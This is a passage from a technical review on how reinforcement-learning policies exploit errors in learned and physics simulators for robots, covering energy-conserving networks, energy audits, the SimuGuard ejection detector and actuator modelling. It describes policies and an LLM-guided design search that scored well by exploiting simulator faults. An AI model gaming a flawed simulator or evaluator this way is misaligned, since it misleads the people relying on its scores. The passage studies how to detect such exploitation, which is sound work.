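The most thorough recent study is Singh's November 2026 audit of the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The simulator takes the last 32 states and joint commands and predicts the next state, 50 times per simulated second. A state has 45 numbers, including the body's velocity, its tilt, and the angle, speed and torque of all 12 joints. A second network predicts foot contacts and whether the robot has fallen. Policies train on runs predicted by these networks, each lasting 100 steps, or 2 seconds.

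The developers released their code, one trained model and one data file. The file holds ten 20-second episodes, all from a simulation of the robot trotting on flat ground. The robot never falls in the 10,000 rows. Singh rebuilt the network, confirmed that its outputs, losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code, and trained new simulators on the file. The main training set had 7,991 transitions, compared with the 6 million the developers report using.

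Singh then trained policies inside three of the rebuilt simulators and one inside the released model. Each policy ran for 80 episodes in a hand-built MuJoCo model of the robot, which served as the reference physics. The developers' walking policy fell there once in 80 episodes.

| Where the policy trained | Imagined return | Falls in MuJoCo | Distance from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 2.07 | 10% | 1.9 × |
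| Three rebuilt simulators | 3.79 to 5.13 | 100% | 6.6 to 7.9 × |

The last column shows how far each policy's imagined states and commands were from the training data, compared with the same distance for the developers' policy. The policies that always fell had higher imagined returns. Part of the difference in returns may come from a penalty for uncertain predictions, which a simulator with only one network for motion could not compute.

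At most 0.2% of the rebuilt simulators' imagined episodes ended in a fall. Even when Singh gave them the true motion leading up to a fall, they predicted it in at most 12% of cases. Their training data contained no examples of falls. But the released model also missed all eight of its own policy's falls in this test, and that policy mostly stayed upright and much closer to the data. Failing to predict falls is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

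More data did not solve the problem. Singh generated 6 million transitions in MuJoCo, nearly half of them from immature policies, heavily disturbed motion and random commands. One simulator trained on them predicted MuJoCo's motion better than the released model at 1, 8 and 100 steps. Yet when the developers' policy ran inside it, 39% of the imagined episodes ended in a fall, while the same policy never fell inside the released model. Singh attributes part of the failure to two training mistakes, scaling the states badly and using only a fraction of the data. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether recordings of failures help.

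This is clear evidence of model exploitation, but Singh did not measure energy, so the case does not yet count as an observed energy-creating exploit. An imagined robot that stays up when a real one would fall may be getting false support from the floor, or the network may have stopped predicting its tilt accurately. Each state includes joint torques and speeds, so someone could begin to tell which by calculating the work done by the motors.

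### Networks with mechanics built in

An alternative is to let the network learn a system's energy and calculate the motion from that. The method comes from Lagrangian mechanics. For a frictionless pendulum of mass m on a rod of length l, at angle q from hanging straight down, the kinetic energy T and potential energy V are

$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\,m l^2 \dot{q}^2, \qquad V = m g l\,(1 - \cos q)$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The *Lagrangian* is the difference L = T − V, and the motion under a motor torque τ follows from

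$$\frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \dot{q}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial q} = \tau$$

The first term is the rate of change of angular momentum and the second brings in gravity, which gives ml²q̈ + mgl sin q = τ. Multiplying both sides by the speed q̇ turns the left side into the rate of change of total energy:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(T + V) = \tau\,\dot{q}$$

So the pendulum gains exactly the energy that the motor supplies. The same result holds for an arm with many joints, whatever its masses and shape.

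A *Lagrangian neural network* takes advantage of this. One part learns the potential energy, and another learns the *mass matrix*, which describes how hard each joint is to accelerate. A fixed formula then gives the acceleration. The learned masses may be wrong, but the network can't produce a force that adds energy from nowhere. The integrator can still add energy, though usually only a little.

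The guarantee applies to the energy as the network calculates it, which may differ from the real energy. Suppose a network learns an inertia of 0.5 kilogram metres squared for an arm whose true inertia is 1. A motor that applies 1 newton-metre over 1 radian does 1 joule of work, and the simulated arm accelerates from rest to 2 radians per second. The network uses the learned inertia to calculate a kinetic energy of 1 joule, so R is zero. A real arm at that speed has 2 joules, which is 1 joule more than the motor supplied. An engineer checking such a model should therefore calculate the energy from measured masses.

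A learned model needs a separate term for friction, and a term with the wrong sign adds energy. Lutter, Listmann and Peters (2019), in *Deep Lagrangian Networks for end-to-end learning of energy-based control*, add a friction torque that opposes the motion and train the network to satisfy the energy balance as well as match the recorded motion. The aim is *passivity*, meaning the system cannot give out more energy than it has stored and received. They warn that an ordinary network can learn an "active system", one with its own source of energy. In a small example from *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026), a friction term that could take either sign was trained on data from a system with no energy losses. It settled on a slightly negative value and fed energy in. Restricting the term to positive values made this impossible.

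*Hamiltonian* networks, which Greydanus and colleagues introduced, are close relatives. They learn the total energy H as a function of position q and momentum p, then calculate the motion as

$$\dot{q} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \dot{p} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}$$

These two equations keep H constant when nothing drives the system. *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics* (2026) compared an ordinary network with a Hamiltonian one, using the same integrator for both. After 100 units of simulated time, the ordinary network's energy had drifted 42 times as far as the Hamiltonian network's and was still drifting, while the Hamiltonian network's error stayed bounded.

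### What lower energy error did for the policy

In *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh and Ravindran tested whether better physics leads to better policies. They ran the same learning algorithm with an ordinary network and with a Lagrangian one, on seven simulated systems without friction or contact. On every system, the Lagrangian network's imagined trajectories had a much lower energy error, the gap between the change in energy and the motors' work. The policies' scores, out of 1,000, improved on only some of them:

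| System | Ordinary network's prediction error, relative to Lagrangian | Score, ordinary | Score, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm reaching a target | 27 × | 943 | 943 |
| Pendulum | 32 × | 787 | 787 |
| Cart with one pole | 25 × | 899 | 900 |
| Cart with two poles | 7 × | 786 | 828 |
| Two-link pendulum | 17 × | 765 | 912 |
| Cart with three poles | 20 × | 757 | 917 |
| Three-link pendulum | 8 × | 740 | 929 |

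On the first three systems, a model at least 25 times as accurate made no difference to the final score but halved the practice needed on the real system. On the other four, small differences in the starting state and errors in the model both grow quickly. The Lagrangian network solved the last three tasks, which the ordinary network failed to solve.

The test systems had no friction and the Lagrangian network assumed none, so the conditions favoured built-in mechanics. Ramesh and Ravindran did not check whether the failed policies had scored highly inside the learned model. The policies may have exploited the model or simply learned from bad predictions.

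Two 2026 studies found smaller benefits. In *Integrating Lagrangian Neural Networks into the Dyna Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, Das, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to balance a pendulum but did not measure energy error. The policy reached the target score after about 30,000 steps with a Lagrangian network and 36,500 with an ordinary network under physical constraints. A better training method for the Lagrangian network reduced the number of steps to 28,500.

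In *PH-Dreamer*, Luan and Shi (2026) used energy equations to guide the training of a model that learns from images. The average score over six simulated tasks rose from 762.5 to 789.2, with more than half of the gain coming from one task, and they call the gains modest. They also report a smaller gap between imagined and real scores, but they compare the average imagined score with the best real score from several runs. On average, the imagined scores were lower than the real ones, whereas exploitation would make them higher.

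### Whether built-in physics improves prediction

The main argument against building in energy conservation is that a simpler assumption explains the benefits attributed to it. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022) tests each assumption in these networks separately. Their better predictions on new data came from the rule that position changes only through velocity, not from conserving energy. Adding that rule to ordinary networks also improved their predictions, including for systems that lose energy.

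Building physics into a learned model also doesn't guarantee accurate long rollouts. In *History-informed Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026), a standard Lagrangian network had the lowest one-step error on a set of pendulums, but its error then grew quickly. A version that used the recent past to estimate velocity and adapt to each pendulum cut the final-step error from 0.483 to 0.271. When Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael penalised a network for violating exact physical constraints, its long-range predictions did not improve.

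But a penalty is weaker than a built-in rule. In *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026), models that conserved energy by construction stayed stable over long rollouts, while ordinary networks of the same size and models with a fixed energy penalty did not. Built-in conservation did not help the models predict what would happen under changed conditions, and it was the wrong assumption for systems that lose energy.

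These results are mostly consistent. Built-in conservation limits energy drift, while much of the gain in accuracy comes from other parts of the design. Drift matters more than accuracy for energy-creating exploits. But the evidence comes largely from pendulums and other small systems, and none of these studies measured whether a trained policy exploited an energy error.

A Lagrangian network with one-way friction is a good choice for an arm or a crane that moves without touching anything. A walking robot makes and breaks contact at every step, which the standard equations don't cover. For walking robots, it is usually safer to keep a conventional physics engine and learn only the part that is hard to model, such as the actuators.

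### Choosing how to train

The easiest protection is to keep imagined rollouts short, which gives errors less time to build up. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a formula for the effect. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most 1 percentage point in total. With a horizon of about 10 steps, the model can wrongly rank one policy above another by at most about 0.8 points out of 10. At 100 steps, the limit is about 50 points out of 100, which is too loose to guarantee much. These numbers don't apply directly to robots, whose states vary continuously, but the trend should still hold. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small gaps between predicted and actual scores on a two-link pendulum, and suggests that this is due to a short horizon and replanning at every step.

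Short rollouts may end before the consequences of a policy's actions appear. If a stumble takes 2 seconds to become a fall, half-second rollouts will miss the fall unless the policy has a good estimate of what comes later. For longer rollouts, it is better to train the network on its own predictions than to always give it the true previous state. In Singh's tests, a network trained only on true states was 10% more accurate one step ahead but had five times the error after 368 steps.

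An uncertainty penalty discourages the policy from entering unfamiliar states. The usual method is to train several networks and subtract their disagreement from the reward. In the released ANYmal model, disagreement ranked errors by size very well, with a correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps. But it understated them by a factor that grew from 6.6 at one step to 31 at 100, so no single penalty weight is right for the whole rollout. In one simulator trained on the 6 million transitions, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, and the policy learned to end each imagined episode after one step. Disagreement also can't reveal an error that all the networks share; for example, five networks trained on data without falls may all predict that the robot will stay up.

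Recordings should therefore include failures, such as falls, slips and stalled motors. To catch false energy, they should also show the machine losing energy, such as by coasting to a stop from different speeds with the motors off. Without such data, a network can't easily separate friction from motor effort. Falls can damage hardware, so engineers may have to collect some of them in a conventional simulator, along with any errors it has.

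The most direct remedy is to run the current policy on the real machine, add the results to the data, retrain the model and repeat. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed this cycle for harder tasks, and Nai and colleagues used it with their battery-current network. Each round corrects the model in the states the policy has reached. A large gap between the imagined and real scores in any round suggests that the policy is still exploiting the model.

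A learned model needs testing again each time it is retrained. After just 20 small updates to the released ANYmal model on fresh MuJoCo data, policies trained in it no longer walked. The best quick check in Singh's audit was to run a trusted walking policy inside each simulator and measure either how well it followed its commands or how much the model's networks disagreed about its motion. Either measure ranked 19 related simulators by the quality of the policies they produced, with a correlation of about 0.8. Prediction error eight steps ahead ranked them partly backwards. But the check may only measure how far each simulator had moved from the released model, and a team building its first simulator may have no trusted policy to run.

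## Auditing a trained policy for false energy

A policy can score highly in simulation by using energy that the real machine couldn't supply. To check for this, an engineer can record a sample of episodes in detail, work out where the energy came from, and rerun the suspicious moments with different simulator settings. This works on any policy because it requires access only to the simulator. It is best at catching energy that the solver creates. To detect an actuator that is too strong or a loss that the model omits, the engineer needs to compare the simulation with figures for the real machine.

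### What to record

The log should cover every physics step, because a fault can begin and end between two of the policy's commands. The fault that threw the simulated can out of its basket lasted one 4-millisecond step. Zhou and colleagues note that a camera records too few frames to catch an event that brief, so video does not show why the can flew out.

For each step, the engineer needs:

- the position and velocity of every body
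- the policy's command, and the force that each actuator actually applied
- any outside force or prescribed motion
- the bodies in each contact, the depth of their overlap, and the impulse between them (force multiplied by time)

Energy can be computed from the positions and velocities. The *Simulation* chapter of MuJoCo's manual describes an optional energy calculation and a way to compute the forces that produce a given motion, which helps when the motion is prescribed. For engines that don't report energy, the robotics library Pinocchio has functions that compute it.

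An audit can easily pair an energy value with the wrong state, because MuJoCo normally calculates energy before it advances the motion. After a step, the stored value still describes the state before that step. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found a similar mismatch in Reacher, a widely used simulated arm, whose observations combine up-to-date joint angles with a fingertip position from earlier in the step. The discrepancy is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, too small to affect scores, and one extra function call removes it.

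MuJoCo also resets the simulation automatically when a value becomes invalid or too large. The log should record these resets, or the largest energy errors may go unnoticed.

The detailed logging tool that Zhou and colleagues built added 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds of computing time to each physics step in one simulator and 23% to the total running time in another. This overhead is acceptable for auditing a few hundred episodes, but usually not for training.

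### Computing the unexplained energy

The unexplained energy R is whatever part of an energy change remains after actuator work, outside work and dissipation. To calculate the work, the engineer has to multiply each force by a speed, and the speed changes during the step. If a constant net force F acts on a mass m for a step of length h and changes its speed from v to v′, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}m\,(v'^2 - v^2) = F h\,\frac{v + v'}{2}$$

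so the average of the two speeds gives exactly the right work. Using the starting speed instead leaves an error of (Fh)²/2m, which looks like false energy.

Suppose a motor pushes a 2-kilogram cart along a level track with 20 newtons, against 2 newtons of friction, and the simulation advances in steps of 10 milliseconds. In step 3 the cart clips a fixed post, and the contact solver throws it forwards.

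| Step | Speed (m/s) | Energy change (J) | Motor work (J) | Friction loss (J) | R (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 to 1.09 | 0.188 | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 1.09 to 1.18 | 0.204 | 0.227 | 0.023 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 1.18 to 3.01 | 7.668 | 0.419 | 0.042 | 7.291 |
| 4 | 3.01 to 3.10 | 0.550 | 0.611 | 0.061 | 0.000 |

The post didn't move, so it can't have supplied the 7.29 joules. The contact log is evidence that the solver added them. It records an impulse of 3.48 newton-seconds from the post, and multiplying that by the cart's average speed of 2.095 metres per second gives the same 7.29 joules.

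If the audit used each step's starting speed instead of its average speed, it would find 0.0081 joules of false energy in each of steps 1 and 2. If the policy pushed the cart back and forth for ten seconds with the same net force, these errors would add up to 8.1 joules, more than the genuine fault created.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael measured how much this choice matters. For a single joint with motor torque u, speed ω and damping b, the power balance is

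$$\frac{dE}{dt} = u\,\omega - b\,\omega^2$$

One study simulated a damped two-link pendulum with a motor, using 15 combinations of damping and step size, and tried to recover the energy balance from the recorded motion alone. Using the power at the start of each step gave a clear result in only 2 of the 15 cases, and the estimated damping was wrong by up to 96%. Averaging the power at the start and end of each step gave a clear result in 14 cases, with errors of at most 0.33%.

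Contacts need separate treatment. Penalty contact stores energy while two bodies overlap, so the account should either include that energy or run from just before the bodies touch until just after they part. Hard landings normally lose energy, which can hide energy added by the solver. If a walking robot loses 5 joules at a footfall and the solver adds 3, an account that ignores impact losses will show R = −2. It is safer to calculate the work each contact does on the two bodies together, as the impulse times their average relative velocity. Over a complete contact, this work should never be positive, because an ordinary contact can only return energy it has received. Engineers who simulate structures already keep such accounts. *Statement of energy balance*, a page from an engineering software manual, lists the work of contact penalties as a separate term and says that the total generally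 stays constant to within 1%.

### Setting the alarm level

Since R is never exactly zero, the engineer needs to know its normal range. One way to find it is to run a harmless policy, such as a slow hand-written controller, for a few hundred episodes and record the largest R in each. An alarm set at the 99th percentile of those values should go off in about one normal episode in a hundred. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) uses the 90th percentile in a reward-tampering detector. That threshold would flag about one normal episode in ten, which is fine if a person reviews each alarm.

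The 1% limit from structural engineering can serve until a baseline exists, but it may be too loose. If the motors do 500 joules of work in an episode, it would allow 5 joules of false energy, twice as much as the flying can received.

The harmless policy should move about as fast as the trained one and touch similar things. Integration errors grow with speed, so a slow baseline would make any fast policy appear to exploit the simulator. The harmless policy's episodes also need checking. In the benchmark with the flying can, 22 of the scripted demonstrations for that task failed, and 16 of those contained the same kind of ejection. An alarm level based on those demonstrations would have included such ejections in the normal range.

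An audit should count each episode as one sample. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael compared healthy simulations with each other 500 times per setting, using a test that should have raised a false alarm 1% of the time. When they cut each run into four pieces and treated the pieces as independent, the false-alarm rate reached 10.2% in one setting, because pieces of one run share the same starting energy. With one value per run, the rate never rose significantly above 1%. They also had to ignore very small differences, because the test could otherwise flag rounding errors in the seventeenth digit.

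A simulator's own energy drift limits what the audit can detect. Acrobot, a standard two-link pendulum task, uses a time step of 0.2 seconds, and its energy drifts by 0.36%. With that step, the energy check of Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael couldn't detect even a 30% error in the mass of a link. With a step of 0.05 seconds, it detected an error of 0.1%.

### Comparing energy with score

Some unexplained energy may not help the policy, so the next step is to check whether high-scoring episodes have more of it. An engineer can compare the top quarter of episodes by score with the bottom quarter, or calculate the correlation between score and R. Positive and negative values of R should be added up separately, or an early gain may cancel a later loss.

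A correlation between R and the score suggests an exploit but doesn't establish one, because fast episodes often score higher and also accumulate more numerical error. Comparing episodes of similar speed helps control for this. The absence of a correlation is only weak evidence against an exploit, since R will vary little if the policy uses the exploit in every episode. In that case, it is more informative to compare the policy with the harmless one and to examine copies saved during training. If R rises along with the score as training proceeds, the policy may be learning to produce it.

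For some tasks, the engineer can run a simpler test by removing every legitimate source of reward. MaxSim's still-water run was one such test. A wave-energy controller that earns any reward in still water must be getting energy from something other than waves.

### Replaying the commands

A replay can show whether the score depends on the false energy. The engineer feeds the recorded commands back into the simulator with one setting changed. If the time step is half as long, each command has to last twice as many steps. A real machine's motion doesn't depend on a simulator's step size, so a large change in R or the score is a warning sign. Under hard contact, R may rise with a shorter step instead of falling.

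Suppose a replay of the cart example with a strict limit on the solver's separation speed removes the kick, leaving the cart at 1.36 metres per second after step 4 instead of 3.10. Then more than half of the cart's final speed in the original run came from the solver.

Long replays are hard to interpret because small differences grow. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael ran a simulated double pendulum in two software releases with the same starting states and commands. The results differed by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ after one step and 0.06 after 400 steps, although the physics had not changed. The replay should therefore switch to the altered setting shortly before the suspicious moment.

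That requires replaying the run exactly up to that point. According to its manual, MuJoCo is deterministic, but an engineer who restarts a run partway through must also restore the previous step's accelerations, which the solver uses as its initial guess. In PhysX, Zhou and colleagues found that restoring a saved state during contact produced paths that diverged by millimetres to centimetres, so they had to rebuild the scene and replay every episode from the beginning.

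The engineer can also rerun the policy under the new setting and let it react. This is a fairer test of what the policy can do, but the episodes no longer match one for one.

Replaying a policy in another physics engine changes many things at once, so a failure there doesn't prove that the policy used an exploit. *SKooP* (2026) reports that Isaac Gym, a fast simulator for training robots, sets the rotational inertia of motors to zero by default, which causes failure in MuJoCo. In *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025), a four-legged robot running the same policy in both engines swayed from side to side in Isaac Gym, while its feet slid in MuJoCo. Raising a friction setting in MuJoCo brought the error close to zero when the robot was standing still or stopping, but only by giving the feet unrealistic grip. Agreement between engines after such tuning is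 equally weak evidence that the policy didn't use an exploit.

### SimuGuard and the flying can

The most complete example of such an audit used SimuGuard, a tool that Zhou and colleagues released in October 2026. It attaches to five existing robot manipulation benchmarks and records every physics step without changing the result. They used it mainly on RoboTwin, a PhysX-based benchmark for two-armed robots, with the general-purpose policies LingBot-VA and HyVLA.

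The detector has three stages. It first looks for an object that touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and changed its velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second within one 4-millisecond step. The object must then travel at least 4 centimetres within 240 milliseconds, and either fly free or keep colliding violently with its container.

The next stage rules out falls. Gravity alone can give an object that falls a height Δz a speed of √(2gΔz), so the detector keeps the event only if the object's peak speed is more than 1.5 times that. The last stage rules out objects the robot moved indirectly, such as bread in a basket the robot knocked across the floor. It discards the event if the object moved less than 1.5 times as fast as whatever was carrying it.

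These stages compare speeds, not work, so SimuGuard doesn't compute R. The detector can flag a 10-gram can moving at 0.5 metres per second, which has about a thousandth of a joule of kinetic energy, but not a 10-kilogram crate that the solver pushes to 0.4 metres per second, which gains 0.8 joules. An audit for false energy would also need the masses and the work done by the robot's contacts. SimuGuard's log can supply most of this data.

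The detector's reliability varies. On the can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips physically implausible, and none of 20 difficult normal clips. When Zhou and colleagues checked flags on two other benchmarks, only 26% on RoboLab and 30% on RoboDojo were real faults. They found one missed fault in 200 unflagged episodes. They therefore treat the detector as a way to choose episodes for a person to review.

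Exact replay let them test possible causes. They took 21 failed can episodes and changed one setting 0.1 seconds before the can flew out:

| Change | Episodes that then succeeded | Can's median peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 1.39 m/s |
| Can ten times heavier | 14 of 21 | 3.72 m/s |
| More solver iterations | 12 of 21 | 11.20 m/s |

The speeds also include 16 successful episodes with an ejection. Only the speed limit kept the can slow. Applying the same changes from the start of the episode turned even failures without an ejection into successes, which shows why the timing of a change matters. As a control, the speed limit was applied briefly in 133 episodes that had no ejection, and no outcome changed.

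The overlap that the solver was correcting did not exist. PhysX reported that the can and the basket wall overlapped by a median of 21.5 millimetres, when in the traced episodes the pieces in question were typically 15 millimetres apart. To find the distance between two shapes, PhysX runs a search that builds small triangles. Version 5.3.1 discards a triangle as too thin when

$$|ab \times ac|^2 \le 2^{-23}$$

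where ab and ac are two of its sides, in metres. This fixed threshold rejects even a right triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres. With the small pieces of a thin basket wall, the search therefore stopped early and returned the wrong points, and the engine reported the gap plus the thickness of the wall as an overlap. Removing 21.5 millimetres in one 4-millisecond step takes 5.4 metres per second.

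PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶. With that value, all 20 of the traced false contacts disappeared, and four real ones remained. Changing this one number in RoboTwin's copy of PhysX reduced the ejections in 60 scripted can demonstrations from 18 to 1.

The fault mostly hurt the policy. On five tasks that involve containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained an ejection. When Zhou and colleagues replayed them with the separation speed limited, 21 became successes. But 19 successful episodes also contained an ejection, and 10 of those became failures when replayed, because a can thrown out of the basket sometimes lands back in it. With these corrections, LingBot-VA's success rate rose from 83.1% to 87.3% and HyVLA's from 90.0% to 91.0%.

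The effect was larger in new episodes run in the repaired engine. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, compared with 89 in the original engine, and HyVLA succeeded in 94, compared with 90. In a further 200 episodes per engine, HyVLA's successes rose from 179 to 196. The repair also made the ranking of five policies match their ranking on a real robot, though the robot test had only 30 attempts per policy.

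In those 10 lucky successes, false energy raised the score, but there is no sign that the policy had learned to cause it. The study examined finished policies and didn't test whether further training would teach a policy to trigger an ejection.

Zhou and colleagues also compared engines by placing the can in 300 positions in the basket, nearly all with a real overlap. PhysX with RoboTwin's settings threw the can in 91% of cases and MuJoCo in 5%. However, limiting the separation speed to 0.1 metres per second reduced PhysX's rate to zero, and a stiffer contact setting raised MuJoCo's to 42%, so the settings matter at least as much as the choice of engine.

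### Finding which law a simulator breaks

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael's diagnostic, from September 2026, is meant to identify the faulty part of the simulator, which an alarm on total energy doesn't do. It uses *invariants*, equations that a correct simulation always satisfies. For a joint angle θ, cos²θ + sin²θ must equal 1. The position of an arm's fingertip must match the position calculated from the arm's joint angles and link lengths. A pendulum's total energy must stay constant if there is no driving force or damping.

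In the *screening* stage, the diagnostic finds the broken equation by checking each equation on recorded motion from the suspect simulator and comparing the errors with those from a trusted simulator. In the *attribution* stage, it derives the equation that the suspect simulator follows, then tests whether changing a single physical constant explains the difference. It can report, for example, that a link's mass is 1.3 instead of 1.0, or that no single constant explains the data.

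Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tested this on 15 faults they had put into simulations of Acrobot and Reacher. Seven were wrong constants, two changed the equations of motion, two were poor numerical settings, and four scrambled the observations. With noise-free data, screening found all 15 and identified the right equations each time, with no false alarms on two healthy simulators. Attribution named all seven wrong constants. With slight measurement noise, screening still found 12 faults, but attribution named only two constants. It is therefore more useful for simulators than for recordings from hardware.

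A simpler method, directly comparing two runs from the same starting point, also detected all 15 faults, but it couldn't identify the broken law. A standard statistical test, given the errors in each equation, identified the right equations for 14 of the 15 faults. So the main benefit came from having the list of equations, which an engineer could write by hand for a simple machine.

The researchers then compared 350 pairs of software releases across 11 standard simulated tasks and found no change in the physics. All 275 pairs for the simpler tasks matched to the last digit. The comparison did, however, reveal the Reacher mismatch and the energy drift in Acrobot.

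Exact physics was more useful for diagnosis than for prediction. Penalising neural networks for breaking the equations did not improve their long-range predictions, and the strongest penalty multiplied their one-step error by 64. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael also gave a policy extra reward based on the pendulum's energy. The policy learned equally fast when they calculated that energy from a model that doubled the mass of one link, so successful training is poor evidence that a simulator is correct.

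The diagnostic doesn't cover walking or grasping, because changing contacts and friction leave no simple equation that always holds. It correctly found no such equation for two simulated running robots. For such tasks, an engineer needs the contact log and R.

### Faults that leave the account balanced

R can be zero even when the policy relies on an actuator that nobody could build. In *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), researchers trained a walking policy for Apollo, a humanoid robot, in a simulator with no limits on joint torque or speed, no joint friction and no delay. They did this to make learning easier, then adapted the behaviour using a second, carefully validated simulator. An energy audit of the training simulator could balance perfectly no matter how much torque the joints applied.

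The audit should therefore compare every actuator's force, speed and power with its rated limits. In step 4 of the cart example, R is zero, but the motor delivers 61 watts. If the motor is rated for 50 watts, the real cart would fall behind the simulated one. The audit should check both peaks and averages, since many motors can exceed their continuous rating for a few seconds before they overheat.

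Missing losses are harder to find because they show up in R only if the engineer recalculates it with friction measured on the real machine, for instance by letting the cart coast to a stop.

Some faults need other checks because the energy balance can miss them. In box surfing, energy balances but momentum doesn't. On RoboLab, SimuGuard found objects that stuck to a gripper after it had opened, including a plate that rose 10 centimetres with one finger. The arm's motors could have done the lifting, so R might be close to zero. Zhou and colleagues caught such cases with a separate rule that flags an object if it keeps moving with the open fingers and nothing else supports it.

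Learned simulators are especially hard to audit because they may not report contact forces. Singh tested whether inconsistencies in the predicted motion could reveal, during a run, that a learned simulator of a four-legged robot had gone badly wrong. The best combined signal scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Singh did not test an energy balance as a signal.

### Patching and searching again

The audit has to be repeated after every fix. The solar-collector search in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, published in May 2026, went through several rounds of auditing and fixing. Its first designs had panels floating in the air and appeared to collect about four times as much energy as a flat panel. A coding agent, working with a human expert, spotted the problem and added a rule that every panel must connect to the ground.

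The next search produced slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels. The simulated light passed through them, so several panels could collect the same light. Comparing the light absorbed with the light entering the structure could have caught this, but not the floating panels, which collected light that had actually entered the structure and were invalid only because nothing held them up.

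After the researchers patched these faults, the best design collected 2.3 times as much as a flat panel and 2.9% more than a human-designed open cube with the same panel area.

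## Fitting the actuator model and testing on hardware

The *actuator model* is the part of the simulation that turns commands into delivered force. If it is inaccurate, the simulated motor may do work that a real one couldn't, and an energy audit alone can't show this. Engineers can build the model from physical formulas or fit a neural network to recordings of the machine. Either way, the final check is to run the policy on hardware, where relying on more force than the motor can deliver may stall the motor, overheat it or break something.

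### What an actuator model has to contain

| Effect | On the real machine | False energy if the model omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Force arrives some milliseconds after the command | Perfectly timed pushes that do more work than real ones |
| Friction | Gears and bearings turn some of the work into heat | Work that reaches the load without loss |
| Backlash | Gear teeth cross a small gap at each reversal before they push | Work from tiny, rapid movements that would barely reach the load |
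| Torque–speed curve | A motor gives less torque the faster it turns | Full torque at high speed, and so too much power |
| Saturation | Torque stops rising at a limit | Very large forces from a large position error |
| Supply limits | All the motors share one battery or power supply | Full power at every joint at once |

Delay matters more as movements get faster. Suppose a policy pushes a leg back and forth five times a second, in step with the leg's velocity. A delay of 20 milliseconds shifts the push by a tenth of a cycle, or 36 degrees, so the work falls to cos 36°, or 81%, of what a model without delay would predict. At ten cycles a second it falls to 31%. A policy trained with the delay could learn to push early. A damping force that arrives between a quarter and three quarters of a cycle late pushes with the motion instead of against it, so the real motor adds energy to a vibration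 that the simulated one would have stopped.

A common approximation for the torque–speed curve is a straight line. For a joint turning forwards at speed q̇, up to a top speed of q̇_max,

$$-\tau_{\max} \;\le\; \tau \;\le\; \tau_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{\dot q}{\dot q_{\max}}\right)$$

The motor can brake with full torque at any speed, but its forward torque falls to zero at top speed. With a maximum torque of 40 newton-metres and a top speed of 20 radians per second, its power peaks at 200 watts at half speed. A model with constant torque would allow 400 watts at that speed and nearly 800 just below top speed, where the real motor delivers almost no power.

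Supply limits need a separate rule because the motors' combined power can be too high even when each motor is within its own rating. Fey, Margolis and colleagues (*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, 2025) applied the straight-line limit to each motor in simulation and also capped the summed power of a robot arm's joints. They found that the cap helped keep the real arm from entering a protective state set by its manufacturer.

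### Collecting data and fitting the model

To fit an actuator model, an engineer records commands and the motion that follows, replays the commands in simulation, and adjusts the model until the simulated motion matches the recording. If the model is a formula, the engineer adjusts physical parameters such as friction, delay and motor inertia.

*Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, 2026) describes such a fit for a motor-driven double pendulum. One team recorded the real pendulum while trial policies swung it, applied the same torques in simulation, and searched for the parameters that brought the two motions closest. They used only the first 1.5 seconds of each run because longer runs made the search harder, and they gave later moments less weight. The team then trained policies on several of the parameter sets they found, so that the policies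 wouldn't depend on a single set.

Different parameter values can fit equally well because their errors cancel out. A motor that produces 10 newton-metres of torque against 2 of friction turns a joint as fast as one that produces 9 against 1, but the first loses twice as much energy to friction. A coasting test isolates the friction, and lifting a known weight then shows how much torque the motor delivers.

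A neural network can capture effects that have no convenient formula. Hwangbo and colleagues introduced this approach in 2019 for ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose motors drive the joints through springs. They trained a network on measured torques to predict each joint's torque from the recent history of its position and velocity errors, then used the network in the simulator where they trained their policies. Other teams used the approach for agile walking on varied terrain, but Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues write in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) that it works only on robots with torque sensors.

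Newer methods fit joint positions instead, which most robots can measure. The network outputs a torque, the simulator computes the resulting motion, and training reduces the gap between that motion and the recording. Schneider and colleagues derive how a torque error appears after one time step:

$$q_{t+1} - \hat q_{t+1} = \Delta t^2\, M^{-1}\,(\tau_t - \hat\tau_t)$$

The hats mark simulated values, Δt is the time step, and M is the arm's mass matrix. If a joint has an inertia of 0.1 kilogram metres squared and the step is 2 milliseconds, a torque error of 1 newton-metre moves the joint by only 0.00004 radians in one step. If the error lasts for a tenth of a second, the joint is about 0.05 radians off. So a model can predict the joint's position accurately one step ahead even when its torque, and therefore its work, is badly wrong.

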